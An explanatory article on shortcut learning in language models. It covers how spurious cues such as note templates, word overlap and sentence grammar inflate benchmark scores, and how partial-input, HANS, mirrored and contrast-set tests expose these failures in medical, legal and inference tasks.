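# Shortcut learning and out-of-distribution failure in language models used for medical and legal text

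## What a shortcut is and why ordinary tests miss it

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model reaches the right answers by relying on a pattern that merely accompanies them in the available data. The model scores well while the pattern holds but fails when it doesn't. Researchers also call such patterns spurious correlations, and call the problem the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary movements. The problem occurs in image classifiers, hiring software and language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict words from large bodies of text. Developers adapt language models to particular tasks through further training or written instructions (prompts).

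Medical and legal text contains many such patterns. A clinical note follows the template of the ward that produced it, and a judgment uses the set phrases of its court. People who buy a system for such text often have little to judge it by except a test score, so the first question is how a model can score well without doing the task.

### Shortcuts, artefacts, leakage and contamination

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the term its usual meaning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned location rather than shape. At least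 three rules fitted the original pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Adding more pictures with the same layout, however many, could not have distinguished between these rules.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training and test data but not under the conditions the task is meant to cover. Someone has to define those conditions. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and for complex tasks nobody can write it down in full. Relying on a ward's template may be legitimate if the model will only be used on that ward, but the same rule becomes a shortcut once the hospital sells the model to a neighbouring hospital.

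An in-distribution test uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Developers usually make one by splitting a single collection at random. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples that differ from the training data in source, time, wording or the relation between cue and label. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use.

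Three further terms describe problems with data, and writers often confuse them. A dataset artefact is a pattern that results from how people made a dataset and that predicts the label without being part of the task. If the writers of a question set tend to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, length is an artefact. A given model may or may not use it as a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the research on language models and concluded that reliance on artefacts had significantly weakened their performance beyond the original data.

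Leakage is information in the input that reveals the answer but would not be available when the system is used. For example, a model meant to predict infection at admission has a leak if its input includes the antibiotic a doctor later prescribed for the infection. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, such as a web page containing an exam question and its answer. Both can raise a score even if every item in the dataset is carefully written.

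### The condition in symbols

Write *x* for a text, *y* for its correct label, *f(x)* for the model's output, and *s* for a cue in the text, such as a word, a heading or the position of an answer. A shortcut does damage when three conditions hold together:

1. The cue predicts the label in the training data: P_train(*y* | *s*) differs from P_train(*y*).
2. The model's output depends on the cue: if someone changes *s* and leaves the rest of the text alone, *f(x)* changes.
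3. The cue has a different relation to the label in use: P_use(*y* | *s*) differs from P_train(*y* | *s*).

Finding an artefact in a dataset shows only that a cue *s* predicts the label *y*. It does not show whether a particular model relies on the cue, or whether the relation between cue and label changes in practice. An in-distribution test cannot detect such a change, however large the test is, because P(*y* | *s*) is the same in the test data as in the training data, apart from chance variation.

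The conditions alone do not determine whether a cue is a shortcut. A cough is a better sign of pneumonia on a winter ward than in a summer clinic because more of the winter patients have pneumonia. Its relation to the label shifts, but doctors would still consider it relevant. Someone who knows the task has to judge whether a cue lies outside it. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, builds that judgement into its definition by calling a spurious attribute "non-predictive" of the label. This cannot be literally true of the training data, where the attribute and the label are correlated. Comparing two distributions avoids this contradiction.

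### An invented example with two hospitals

Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The following text version is entirely invented and uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

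Suppose a model must decide from a clinical note whether a patient has heart failure, and half the patients do. Hospital A sends most heart-failure patients to one ward, which has its own note template. The template's presence or absence matches the diagnosis in 90% of A's notes. Hospital B uses the same template for a random half of its patients, so the two match in 50% of B's notes. Call a model that uses only the template the cue model. The evidence model instead uses symptoms and test results, and is right 85% of the time at both hospitals, with or without the template.

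| | Notes from A | Notes from B | Notes from A where template and diagnosis disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue model | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Evidence model | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If the buyers test both models on held-out notes from A, they choose the cue model, which does no better than chance at B. A bigger test at A makes them more certain of the wrong choice, because the standard error of the five-point lead falls from about 1.5 points with 1,000 notes to about 0.5 with 10,000. Pooling the hospitals' notes and drawing the test set at random does not necessarily help, because the cue model still scores higher if more than seven-eighths of the pooled notes come from A.

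If the evidence gives only a yes-or-no verdict, even a better model would gain no accuracy at A by using it alongside the template. When the two conflict in notes from A, the template is right 61% of the time, so the most accurate rule always follows the template and the evidence never changes an answer. Graded evidence would help somewhat, since very strong signs could outweigh the template. Real hospitals differ in far more than their templates, which makes real cases harder to interpret than this one.

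### Why training does not steer away from the cue

Standard training prefers the cue model for the same reason the buyers do. It adjusts the model to minimise average loss, where the loss is a penalty for each wrong or hesitant answer. Ye and colleagues set this beside an alternative. Sort the examples into groups *g*, one for each combination of label and cue. Then

L_avg = Σ_g P(*g*) · E[loss | *g*]  and  L_worst = max_g E[loss | *g*].

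L_avg does not distinguish the cue from legitimate evidence. It weights each group by its size, and the groups in which cue and label disagree make up only 10% of the notes at hospital A. If the loss is the error rate, the cue model has an average loss of 0.10 and a worst-group loss of 1, while the evidence model has 0.15 on both measures. Training on L_worst instead of L_avg would therefore favor the evidence model. In its basic form, though, this method requires someone to identify the cue and label the groups beforehand, which can't be done for unsuspected cues, the ones most likely to cause trouble.

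The average-loss argument explains why a model would rely on a cue that predicts the training labels better than the evidence does, but not why it would rely on a cue that is right 90% of the time when the same data contain a rule that is always right. Explaining that requires looking at the order in which a model learns patterns during training.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses such a case exactly. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, *y* = −*x*₁*x*₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the cue and equals the label with probability 1 − λ. The rest are noise. A network with one hidden layer learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual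 training method, which makes a small correction after each fresh batch of examples.

All the weights start tiny. The cue correlates with the label by itself, so examples push the weight on it in a consistent direction from the first steps. The XOR pair pushes a neuron only to the extent that the neuron already leans towards the right combination of the two numbers. Both components then grow geometrically at comparable rates, but the cue has a head start because the steady push on the XOR component is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

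Later in training, the network's early reliance on the cue hinders it from learning the XOR rule. The loss function gives each example less weight as the network classifies it correctly with more confidence. Once the network can classify most examples confidently from the cue, those examples contribute almost nothing further to training, even though they also follow the XOR rule. Only the few examples where the cue is wrong still carry much weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the cue is nearly perfect, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the cue and label agree and to 0 where they disagree. This happens after roughly the number of examples that the same kind of network would need to learn XOR without the cue. Geirhos and colleagues had noted in 2020 that the common cross-entropy loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the proof describes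 this process mathematically in one setting.

In a simulation with 100 input numbers and a cue that agreed with the label in 90% of cases, the cue came to dominate and the component for the real rule, XOR, stayed small. With weaker cues, several neurons picked up XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the cue. For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive the rate at which the real rule grows once the cue is in place, 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of cases in which the cue disagrees with the label. The rate is about 0.40 for a 90% cue and 0.09 for a 99% cue, so the real rule grows less than a quarter as fast with the more reliable cue.

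The theorem's setting is much simpler than a language model reading clinical notes. It covers a network with one hidden layer, two-valued data, a single cue and a single real rule, and it requires the cue's exceptions to become vanishingly rare as *d* grows. A large language model has also learned a great deal before it is trained on a new task, so the features that are easy for it to learn may differ from those that are easy for an untrained network. Still, other studies have found similar tendencies in different settings. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found in experiments that stronger or simpler cues slow the learning of the real features, and that networks retain the cues even after learning those features fully. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved for a linear model that average-loss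 training can converge to a rule that gives the shortcut more weight than the stable feature.

Many users of current models do no training and only write a prompt. The three conditions still apply, but the model's original training text and any worked examples in the prompt take the place of the training set. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) survey cues from both sources in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to decode ciphers that shift each letter by a fixed number of places. It scored 50% or more for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% for all the others, though the decoding procedure is the same for every shift. Several studies in the survey found that larger models of that period were more prone to shortcuts than smaller ones.

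### Tests that can expose a shortcut

A partial-input test removes the part of the input needed to work out the answer. If a model still succeeds, there must be another way to predict the label from what remains. This happened with the inference benchmarks that classifiers solved from half of each item. The test does not show that a model given the whole input uses the same method.

A perturbation test compares performance on the same item before and after a controlled change, such as reordering the answer options. Song and colleagues describe the fluctuation rate, which is the share of predictions that change. A counterfactual edit is a perturbation that changes only one factor, such as a suspected cue. For example, a tester could swap the template at the top of a note while keeping every symptom. This kind of edit is the most direct check on whether the output depends on the cue.

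An adversarial test uses items that people or programs have found or written to make the model fail, but that a competent person would still get right. Such a test can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't show how often the weakness matters, because the items were chosen for making the model fail. The same reservation applies to the advice of Geirhos and colleagues that a good OOD test should be hard for most current models. Such tests are useful for directing research, but they mislead anyone who wants to know an error rate.

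External validation tests a finished system at a site or on a population that was not used to build it. This comes closest to measuring how the system will perform in use, but on its own it cannot identify the cause of a poor result.

### Four explanations for a fall in the score

Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut accounts for its good score. A drop in score after someone changes a test also calls for caution, because a shortcut is one of four possible explanations, and several may be true at once.

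If the model relies on a shortcut that the change has broken, its wrong answers should be the ones the cue favours, and its score should not fall much on items where the cue and label still agree. An even decline across all items is much weaker evidence of a shortcut.

Memorised items can produce a similar fall in score. A model trained on a question and its answer may give the right answer to the original wording but lose it after any rewording, even one that leaves every cue unchanged. New questions written in the original style after the model's training ended help to separate the two causes. A model that depended on memorised items should do worse on them, whereas one that depends on a cue should keep its score as long as the new questions contain that cue. Geirhos and colleagues reasonably treat a student's rote learning as related to shortcut learning, but the two problems have different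 remedies.

Sometimes the change makes the question harder or ambiguous. For example, removing a laboratory value may remove the only evidence for the diagnosis, in which case competent doctors would do worse too. Having doctors answer the altered questions can test for this. Without their scores, there is little basis for calling the model's decline a failure.

Finally, a drop in score can come from sampling noise. Say a model gets 80 of 100 questions right before the questions are changed and 74 after, with ten answers going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the change made no difference, a split at least that uneven would turn up about 18% of the time. Many language models also vary their answers from one run to the next on identical input, so some of those fourteen reversals might have occurred without any change to the questions. Running the original questions twice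 gives an estimate of how many.

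## Inference benchmarks solved from half the input

Partial-input tests became well known through research on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it might be either. Many other language tasks reduce to NLI. For instance, checking a summary of a medical record means deciding whether the record entails each sentence in the summary.

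In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to decide how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so the hypothesis alone should rarely be enough to determine the label. In 2018, however, researchers found that simple classifiers could correctly label more than half the items in two popular NLI datasets without seeing the premise. The models of that period are obsolete, but the work produced many of the tests that researchers still use to look for shortcuts.

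### Word choices that gave away the label

Samuel Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) in 2015 by showing photo captions to paid online crowd workers. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced about 550,000 labelled pairs. MultiNLI, a later dataset of about 425,000 pairs, used text from fiction, letters, phone calls and other genres instead of captions.

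*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical SNLI item. Given the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", a crowd worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock" for entailment, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" for neutral, and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" for contradiction. Each sentence is fine on its own, but many workers used the same quick methods. They made a detail vaguer to write a sentence that was certainly true, added a motive for one that was possibly true, and added a negation for one that was false.

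SNLI's instructions may have encouraged annotators to reuse certain words. The sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets sitting on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" ended up among the words most typical of entailment.

To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

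PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label)) ]

The value is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Vague expressions such as "some", "at least" and "various" were associated with entailment. "Tall", "sad", "popular" and "because" were associated with neutral, and "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" with contradiction. Other words associated with contradiction were "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length was also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

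No single word was very common, so a classifier had to combine many weak cues. Reading the items individually would not have exposed the problem, since each is correctly labelled.

### Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a standard text classifier that uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses and their labels. It classified 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on genres that were in the training data and 52.3% on genres that weren't, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

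At about the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural classifier on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Its accuracy was 69.0% against 34.3% on SNLI, the widest gap, and 55.5% against 35.5% on MultiNLI. In both datasets, people had been asked to write the hypotheses. The gains were smaller where people had only judged existing pairs or software had converted another dataset into NLI form, and on four datasets there were none.

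The reasons for success also differed between datasets. In one, software had produced many of the false hypotheses by swapping in words that did not fit, so bad grammar indicated a false hypothesis. In another, the classifier scored 86.6% from the hypothesis alone, above the best published result for models given both premise and hypothesis (80.6%). The hypotheses in that dataset included statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using general knowledge to judge them is not strictly wrong. A high score from partial input may therefore reflect such knowledge as well as artefacts. Researchers have since run similar tests on medical exam questions, for example by withholding the answer options.

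Gururangan and colleagues then tested how much the leading models of the time, which read both the premise and the hypothesis, relied on the same cues. They called an item easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard if it had not. The best of three models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts.

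The split supports a weaker conclusion, that easy items, which made up two-thirds of the test, inflated the overall score of 86.5%. The hard items are by definition the ones fastText got wrong, so a model that gave the same answers as fastText would have scored zero on them. A model that scores 72.7% on them must be getting a good deal of information from the premise. Some hard items may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues.

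Deleting the easy items can replace one cue with another. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in the neutral and entailed items and becomes a cue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the cues across the labels.

### HANS and the word-overlap rules

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect shortcuts that involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused the words of the premise. They tested three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one before. Their dataset, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 10,000 items for each version, and the rule gives the right answer for half of them.

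McCoy and colleagues mainly tested BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, after training it further on MultiNLI. It scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. Its scores on HANS, where guessing between the two labels would give 50%, were as follows.

| Rule: the premise entails... | Example where the rule misleads | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
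| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete grammatical unit in it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The results split by label show that BERT was following a rule, although its average of about 55% over all six groups would by itself suggest guessing. When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT was wrong every time.

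McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the items were simply too hard. Three linguists averaged 97%, but ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that such workers had reached on MultiNLI in another study, so HANS is harder than MultiNLI. Difficulty alone does not explain BERT's errors, however, because almost all of them were on items where the answer was not entailment. The crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of item, scoring 75% where the answer was entailment and 77% where it was not.

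Much of this comes from the training data. MultiNLI's training set contained 2,158 items that supported the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT scored close to 100% on HANS and did no worse on MultiNLI. They then repeated the training with some sentence types left out, including the valid inference from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". The original BERT had got every item of this type right, but the retrained one got every item wrong. The new training data still contained passive sentences with invalid conclusions, so BERT had probably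 learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

### An argument test and its mirror image

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task is closer to legal work. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects the reason to the claim. In one item the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task.

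Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this result suspiciously good for a model with just 1,210 training items, so they looked for cue words. They measured each cue's coverage, the share of all items where it appears in one warrant but not the other, and its productivity, the share of those items where the warrant with the cue is correct. The strongest cue was "not", with 64% coverage and 61% productivity over the whole dataset.

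In the test portion, though, the productivity of "not", the best-known cue, was only 52%. A rule that chose the warrant with "not" and otherwise guessed at random would have scored less than 52%, so other cues must have contributed to BERT's result. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, with no claim or reason, its best run still reached 71%.

They explained the remaining six points by adding two separate gains, four points from also showing BERT the reason and two from also showing it the claim. This sum is weak evidence because both gains compare best runs. The extra text lowered BERT's median score.

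The mirrored dataset provides much better evidence because it pairs every item with a copy in which the claim is negated and the other warrant is correct. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", for example, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so no word in it can predict the answer, and a model that ignores the claim scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, had a median accuracy of 50.5% and a best run of 53.3%.

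Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is a fair conclusion about the model they trained on this small dataset, but BERT might still have learned the task from better data. It did beat chance after training on mirrored items, though Niven and Kao attributed this to further cues in the combinations of claim and warrant.

### Contrast sets

HANS uses sentences built from templates and tests only for rules that its makers already suspected models of using. The mirrored argument test relied on the fact that negating the claim in the original design happened to reverse the answer every time. Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a method that suits almost any dataset and does not require anyone to identify the cue first.

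To build a contrast set C(*x*), people who know the task write variants of a real test item *x* and label each one correctly. The set is a sample of pairs (*x*′, *y*′) in which the distance between *x* and *x*′ is below some limit ε. A model is consistent on the set only if *f*(*x*′) = *y*′ for every pair. In the item about the two dogs, an editor could move them from a field to a hotel corridor, so that "There are animals outdoors" no longer follows. A model that reads only the hypothesis gives the same answer before and after the edit, so it must fail the set.

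Consistency is stricter than accuracy, so the two scores are not comparable. A model that is right 85% of the time, with independent errors, will get all of a set of four right only 52% of the time, even if it uses no shortcut. The results also depend on the editors, who may miss the variants that matter.

### What a partial-input score can prove

The main objection to the hypothesis-only results is that a model trained on both sentences need not rely on the artefacts that a classifier has to use when it never sees the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger took items that a partial-input classifier had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became right. Models trained on the full input could still predict the new label, even where the hypothesis pointed strongly to the old one.

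Success on partial input therefore establishes only the first of the three conditions for a damaging shortcut. The objection does not apply to BERT's results on HANS or on the mirrored arguments, because those experiments tested the full model. It also does not hold for every dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied a related test to other tasks and found that reliance on part of the input varied with the task and the data.

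*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. It tests directly whether the models use a cue by moving the cue within the record of the agent's work while leaving the error where it was.

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a model performs poorly when given only part of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding code words to SNLI. They put one word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. When the premise contained A, for example, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, D meant neutral and F meant contradiction. A model that saw both sentences could score 100% without understanding either, but a model that saw only one could learn nothing from its code word.

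Feng and colleagues found a milder version in the real data. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from SNLI's hypotheses alone. When it also received the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving about 15% of the items that had looked hard. In one, the noun "camera" led it to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, because people in the training captions smile at cameras. They call this an artefact, but it could also pass for a sensible guess from very little evidence, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

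A weak classifier can also fail where a stronger one would succeed. When Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) introduced *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, their simple neural models did no better than guessing in one experiment. The researchers took this as a sign that the words alone could not solve the task. Two years later, BERT reached 71% accuracy from the warrants alone.

A narrow gap between partial-input and full-input scores can mean either that the partial input gives the answers away or that the items are too difficult for the model even with the full input. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote items over three rounds to fool the models of the time. In the second round, a leading model trained on this dataset scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. The paper attributes this small gap to the difficulty of the items.

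### Large language models on similar tests

Large language models can answer NLI questions from a prompt, without training on SNLI or MultiNLI, so they don't necessarily pick up those datasets' cues in the same way. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight such models, mostly from 2023, and later added two from the Llama 3 series. Their Shortcut Suite includes 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI items and 3,000 HANS items for each rule. The table gives accuracy for some of these models when the prompt contained no worked examples. The last three columns cover only the HANS items for which the rule gives the wrong answer.

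| Model | Ordinary items | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.5% | 96.8% | 39.9% | 11.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-4 was about as good as BERT on ordinary items and far better on the misleading ones. It no longer confused who did what to whom, but it still made many errors on the subsequence items. HANS had been public since 2019, so GPT-4's training data may have contained it, which could explain some of the improvement.

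A low score on these items does not prove that a model relies on overlapping words, because a model that always answers "entailment" would also score near zero. BERT's 84% on MultiNLI rules out this explanation for BERT. But Llama 2 13B tended to answer "entailment" even on ordinary items, so its 0.8% may partly reflect this general bias.

Worked examples in the prompt sometimes lowered accuracy. On the misleading constituent items, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 40.2% with no examples, 9.3% with three examples from MultiNLI, and 35.0% with examples from the shortcut datasets. Asking models to reason step by step usually helped. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on the constituent items from 80.0% to 94.0%, but lowered its accuracy on the subsequence items from 73.5% to 61.3%.

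Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless the prompt asks for reasoning, which agrees with several studies that Song and colleagues surveyed. But the results from Yuan and colleagues are mixed. When the prompt included worked examples, Llama 2's accuracy on the misleading constituent items fell steadily with model size, from 33.1% to 12.1% to 1.6%. Without examples, the smallest model scored 25.4%, the middle one 0.8% and the largest 34.9%.

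Another test checked for the old association between negation and contradiction. Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant truth, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses of ordinary items, which leaves the correct label unchanged. GPT-4's score fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often, as expected if it were using negation as a shortcut. But padding without negation, such as "red is red" repeated five times, also lowered its score, to 67.4%, so some of the drop probably came from the strangeness of the text. Yuan and colleagues give no human scores for the padded items, so it isn't clear how much the padding would trouble a careful reader.

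Later models have overtaken all of these, and the figures are a poor guide to how a 2026 system would perform. Recent work has mostly returned to older models or built new datasets. *UNMASK* (2026) trained BERT on MultiNLI again and got almost the same result as in 2019, scoring 84.6% on ordinary items and 9.5% (±9.8) on those where lexical overlap misleads. Its method, which searches for shortcuts and trains the model to avoid them, raised the second score to 54.3% (±18.9).

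For newer language models, *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on inference items involving metaphors tended to be higher when the two sentences shared more of their wording, and lower when the sentences were long. This is only a correlation, and pairs with similar wording may simply be easier. Dataset makers now look for these cues before they publish. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that a program guessing the labels from word overlap alone reached a weighted F1 of 57% on the unfiltered items. Filtering lowered this to 54% on the normal version and 40% on the hard one.

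## Sentence patterns mistaken for subject matter

HANS tested rules about the words that two sentences share. A model can also respond to the grammar of a single sentence if one grammatical pattern occurs mostly with one topic in its training data. Professional text often repeats such patterns. For example, thousands of clinical notes contain sentences with the same structure as "Patient denies fever" and "Patient denies nausea".

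Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call such a pattern a syntactic template, a sequence of parts of speech that occurs frequently in a body of text. They treat a template *t* as spuriously predictive in a domain *d* (a subject area) when P(*t* | *d*) is much larger than P(*t*). To test whether a model relies on this link between template and domain, they compare its answers to five versions of the same question.

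### Five ways to ask about Paris

| Version | Question | Keeps the grammar | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | yes | yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | yes | yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | yes | no |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | yes | no |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | no | yes |

The antonym and disfluent versions have no right answer, so a model that still answers "France" may be responding to the grammar. Shaib and colleagues report that a trained model answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

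Memorisation could also explain that answer. Paris and France appear together so often that a model might output "France" after almost any sentence containing "Paris". The researchers therefore added a cross-domain test, which puts the same pair of names into a template from another domain. Accuracy should fall if the model's answer depends on a link between template and domain, but not if the model has memorised the pair.

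### Training with one template for each kind of fact

Shaib and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on OLMo-2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. They further trained models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 21,606 examples. The examples covered 17 kinds of fact, such as a place's country or a book's author, and each kind had its own template. For countries, one training sentence was "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]", and the model had to supply the country.

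The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned models, which had already received general training in following instructions. "Own" means the template matched the kind of fact, and "other" means it came from a different domain.

| Model and template | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, own | 93% | 91% | 90% | 24% | 53% |
| 1B, other | 42% | 40% | 41% | 25% | 44% |
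| 7B, own | 92% | 91% | 90% | 22% | 75% |
| 7B, other | 51% | 43% | 49% | 27% | 63% |
| 13B, own | 94% | 93% | 93% | 13% | 84% |
| 13B, other | 40% | 42% | 56% | 24% | 50% |

The largest model's accuracy with the exact wording fell from 94% to 40% when the template came from another domain, so it had not simply memorised the pairs. Larger models handled paraphrases of the right template better, but neither size nor instruction tuning eliminated the cross-domain drop. Without instruction tuning, the 13B model's accuracy fell by 57 points.

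The 13B model scored as well with antonyms as with synonyms, and Shaib and colleagues take this as evidence that grammar can override meaning. However, their antonym sentence for countries says that a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. Lacking a detachment arguably means being attached, so the sentence may just be a clumsy version of the original. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored a change of meaning.

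The disfluent results also count against a purely grammatical explanation. These sentences kept the parts of speech in order but used random words, as in "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under". If grammar alone had prompted the answer, accuracy should have stayed high, but it was 13% for the largest model. Models in this experiment answered the nonsense questions correctly at most 28% of the time, although Zewe writes in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense.

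A further problem is the vague wording of the templates. Shaib and colleagues avoided phrases such as "is located in" because these would have revealed the domain, so the template became the main guide to which fact the model should supply. One template was normally used to say what kind of thing something is. When it was applied to Catalonia, one model answered "province" instead of "Spain". A person who had learned from the same examples might well have given the same answer.

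The experiment shows that a model can learn to associate a sentence template with a type of answer, and that the association persists when words are replaced with synonyms. It doesn't show that a model would follow the template if the question plainly said what was wanted. Real training data rarely pair each domain with exactly one template. Shaib and colleagues say their results hold without such a clean separation, but this experiment did not vary the strength of the pairing.

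### Testing finished models

Shaib and colleagues also devised a procedure for models that are already trained. They took templates from FlanV2, a training collection that places existing questions and answers in a fixed set of instructions. A tester puts one item, such as a tweet whose sentiment the model must label, into every available template. A template counts as in-domain for that item if the model answers correctly with it, and as cross-domain if the model fails. The tester then tries the synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions of each template.

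They applied this to tweets and SNLI inference items, each with three possible labels. The table gives in-domain accuracy, then cross-domain accuracy.

| Model | Tweets, synonym | Tweets, disfluent | Inference, synonym | Inference, disfluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 15% → 14% | 61% → 46% | 33% → 31% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% → 33% | 83% → 56% | 84% → 81% | 60% → 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 44% | 25% → 44% | 53% → 22% | 63% → 50% |
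| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 50% → 50% | 44% → 21% | 89% → 74% |

OLMo-2-7B is the only one of these models known to have been trained on both datasets. Its accuracy fell by 37 points for tweets with synonyms, but it did badly on disfluent instructions in both settings. Under the paper's classification, a model that links grammar to a domain should score high on disfluent in-domain text. OLMo's low scores are more consistent with a link between particular words and the domain.

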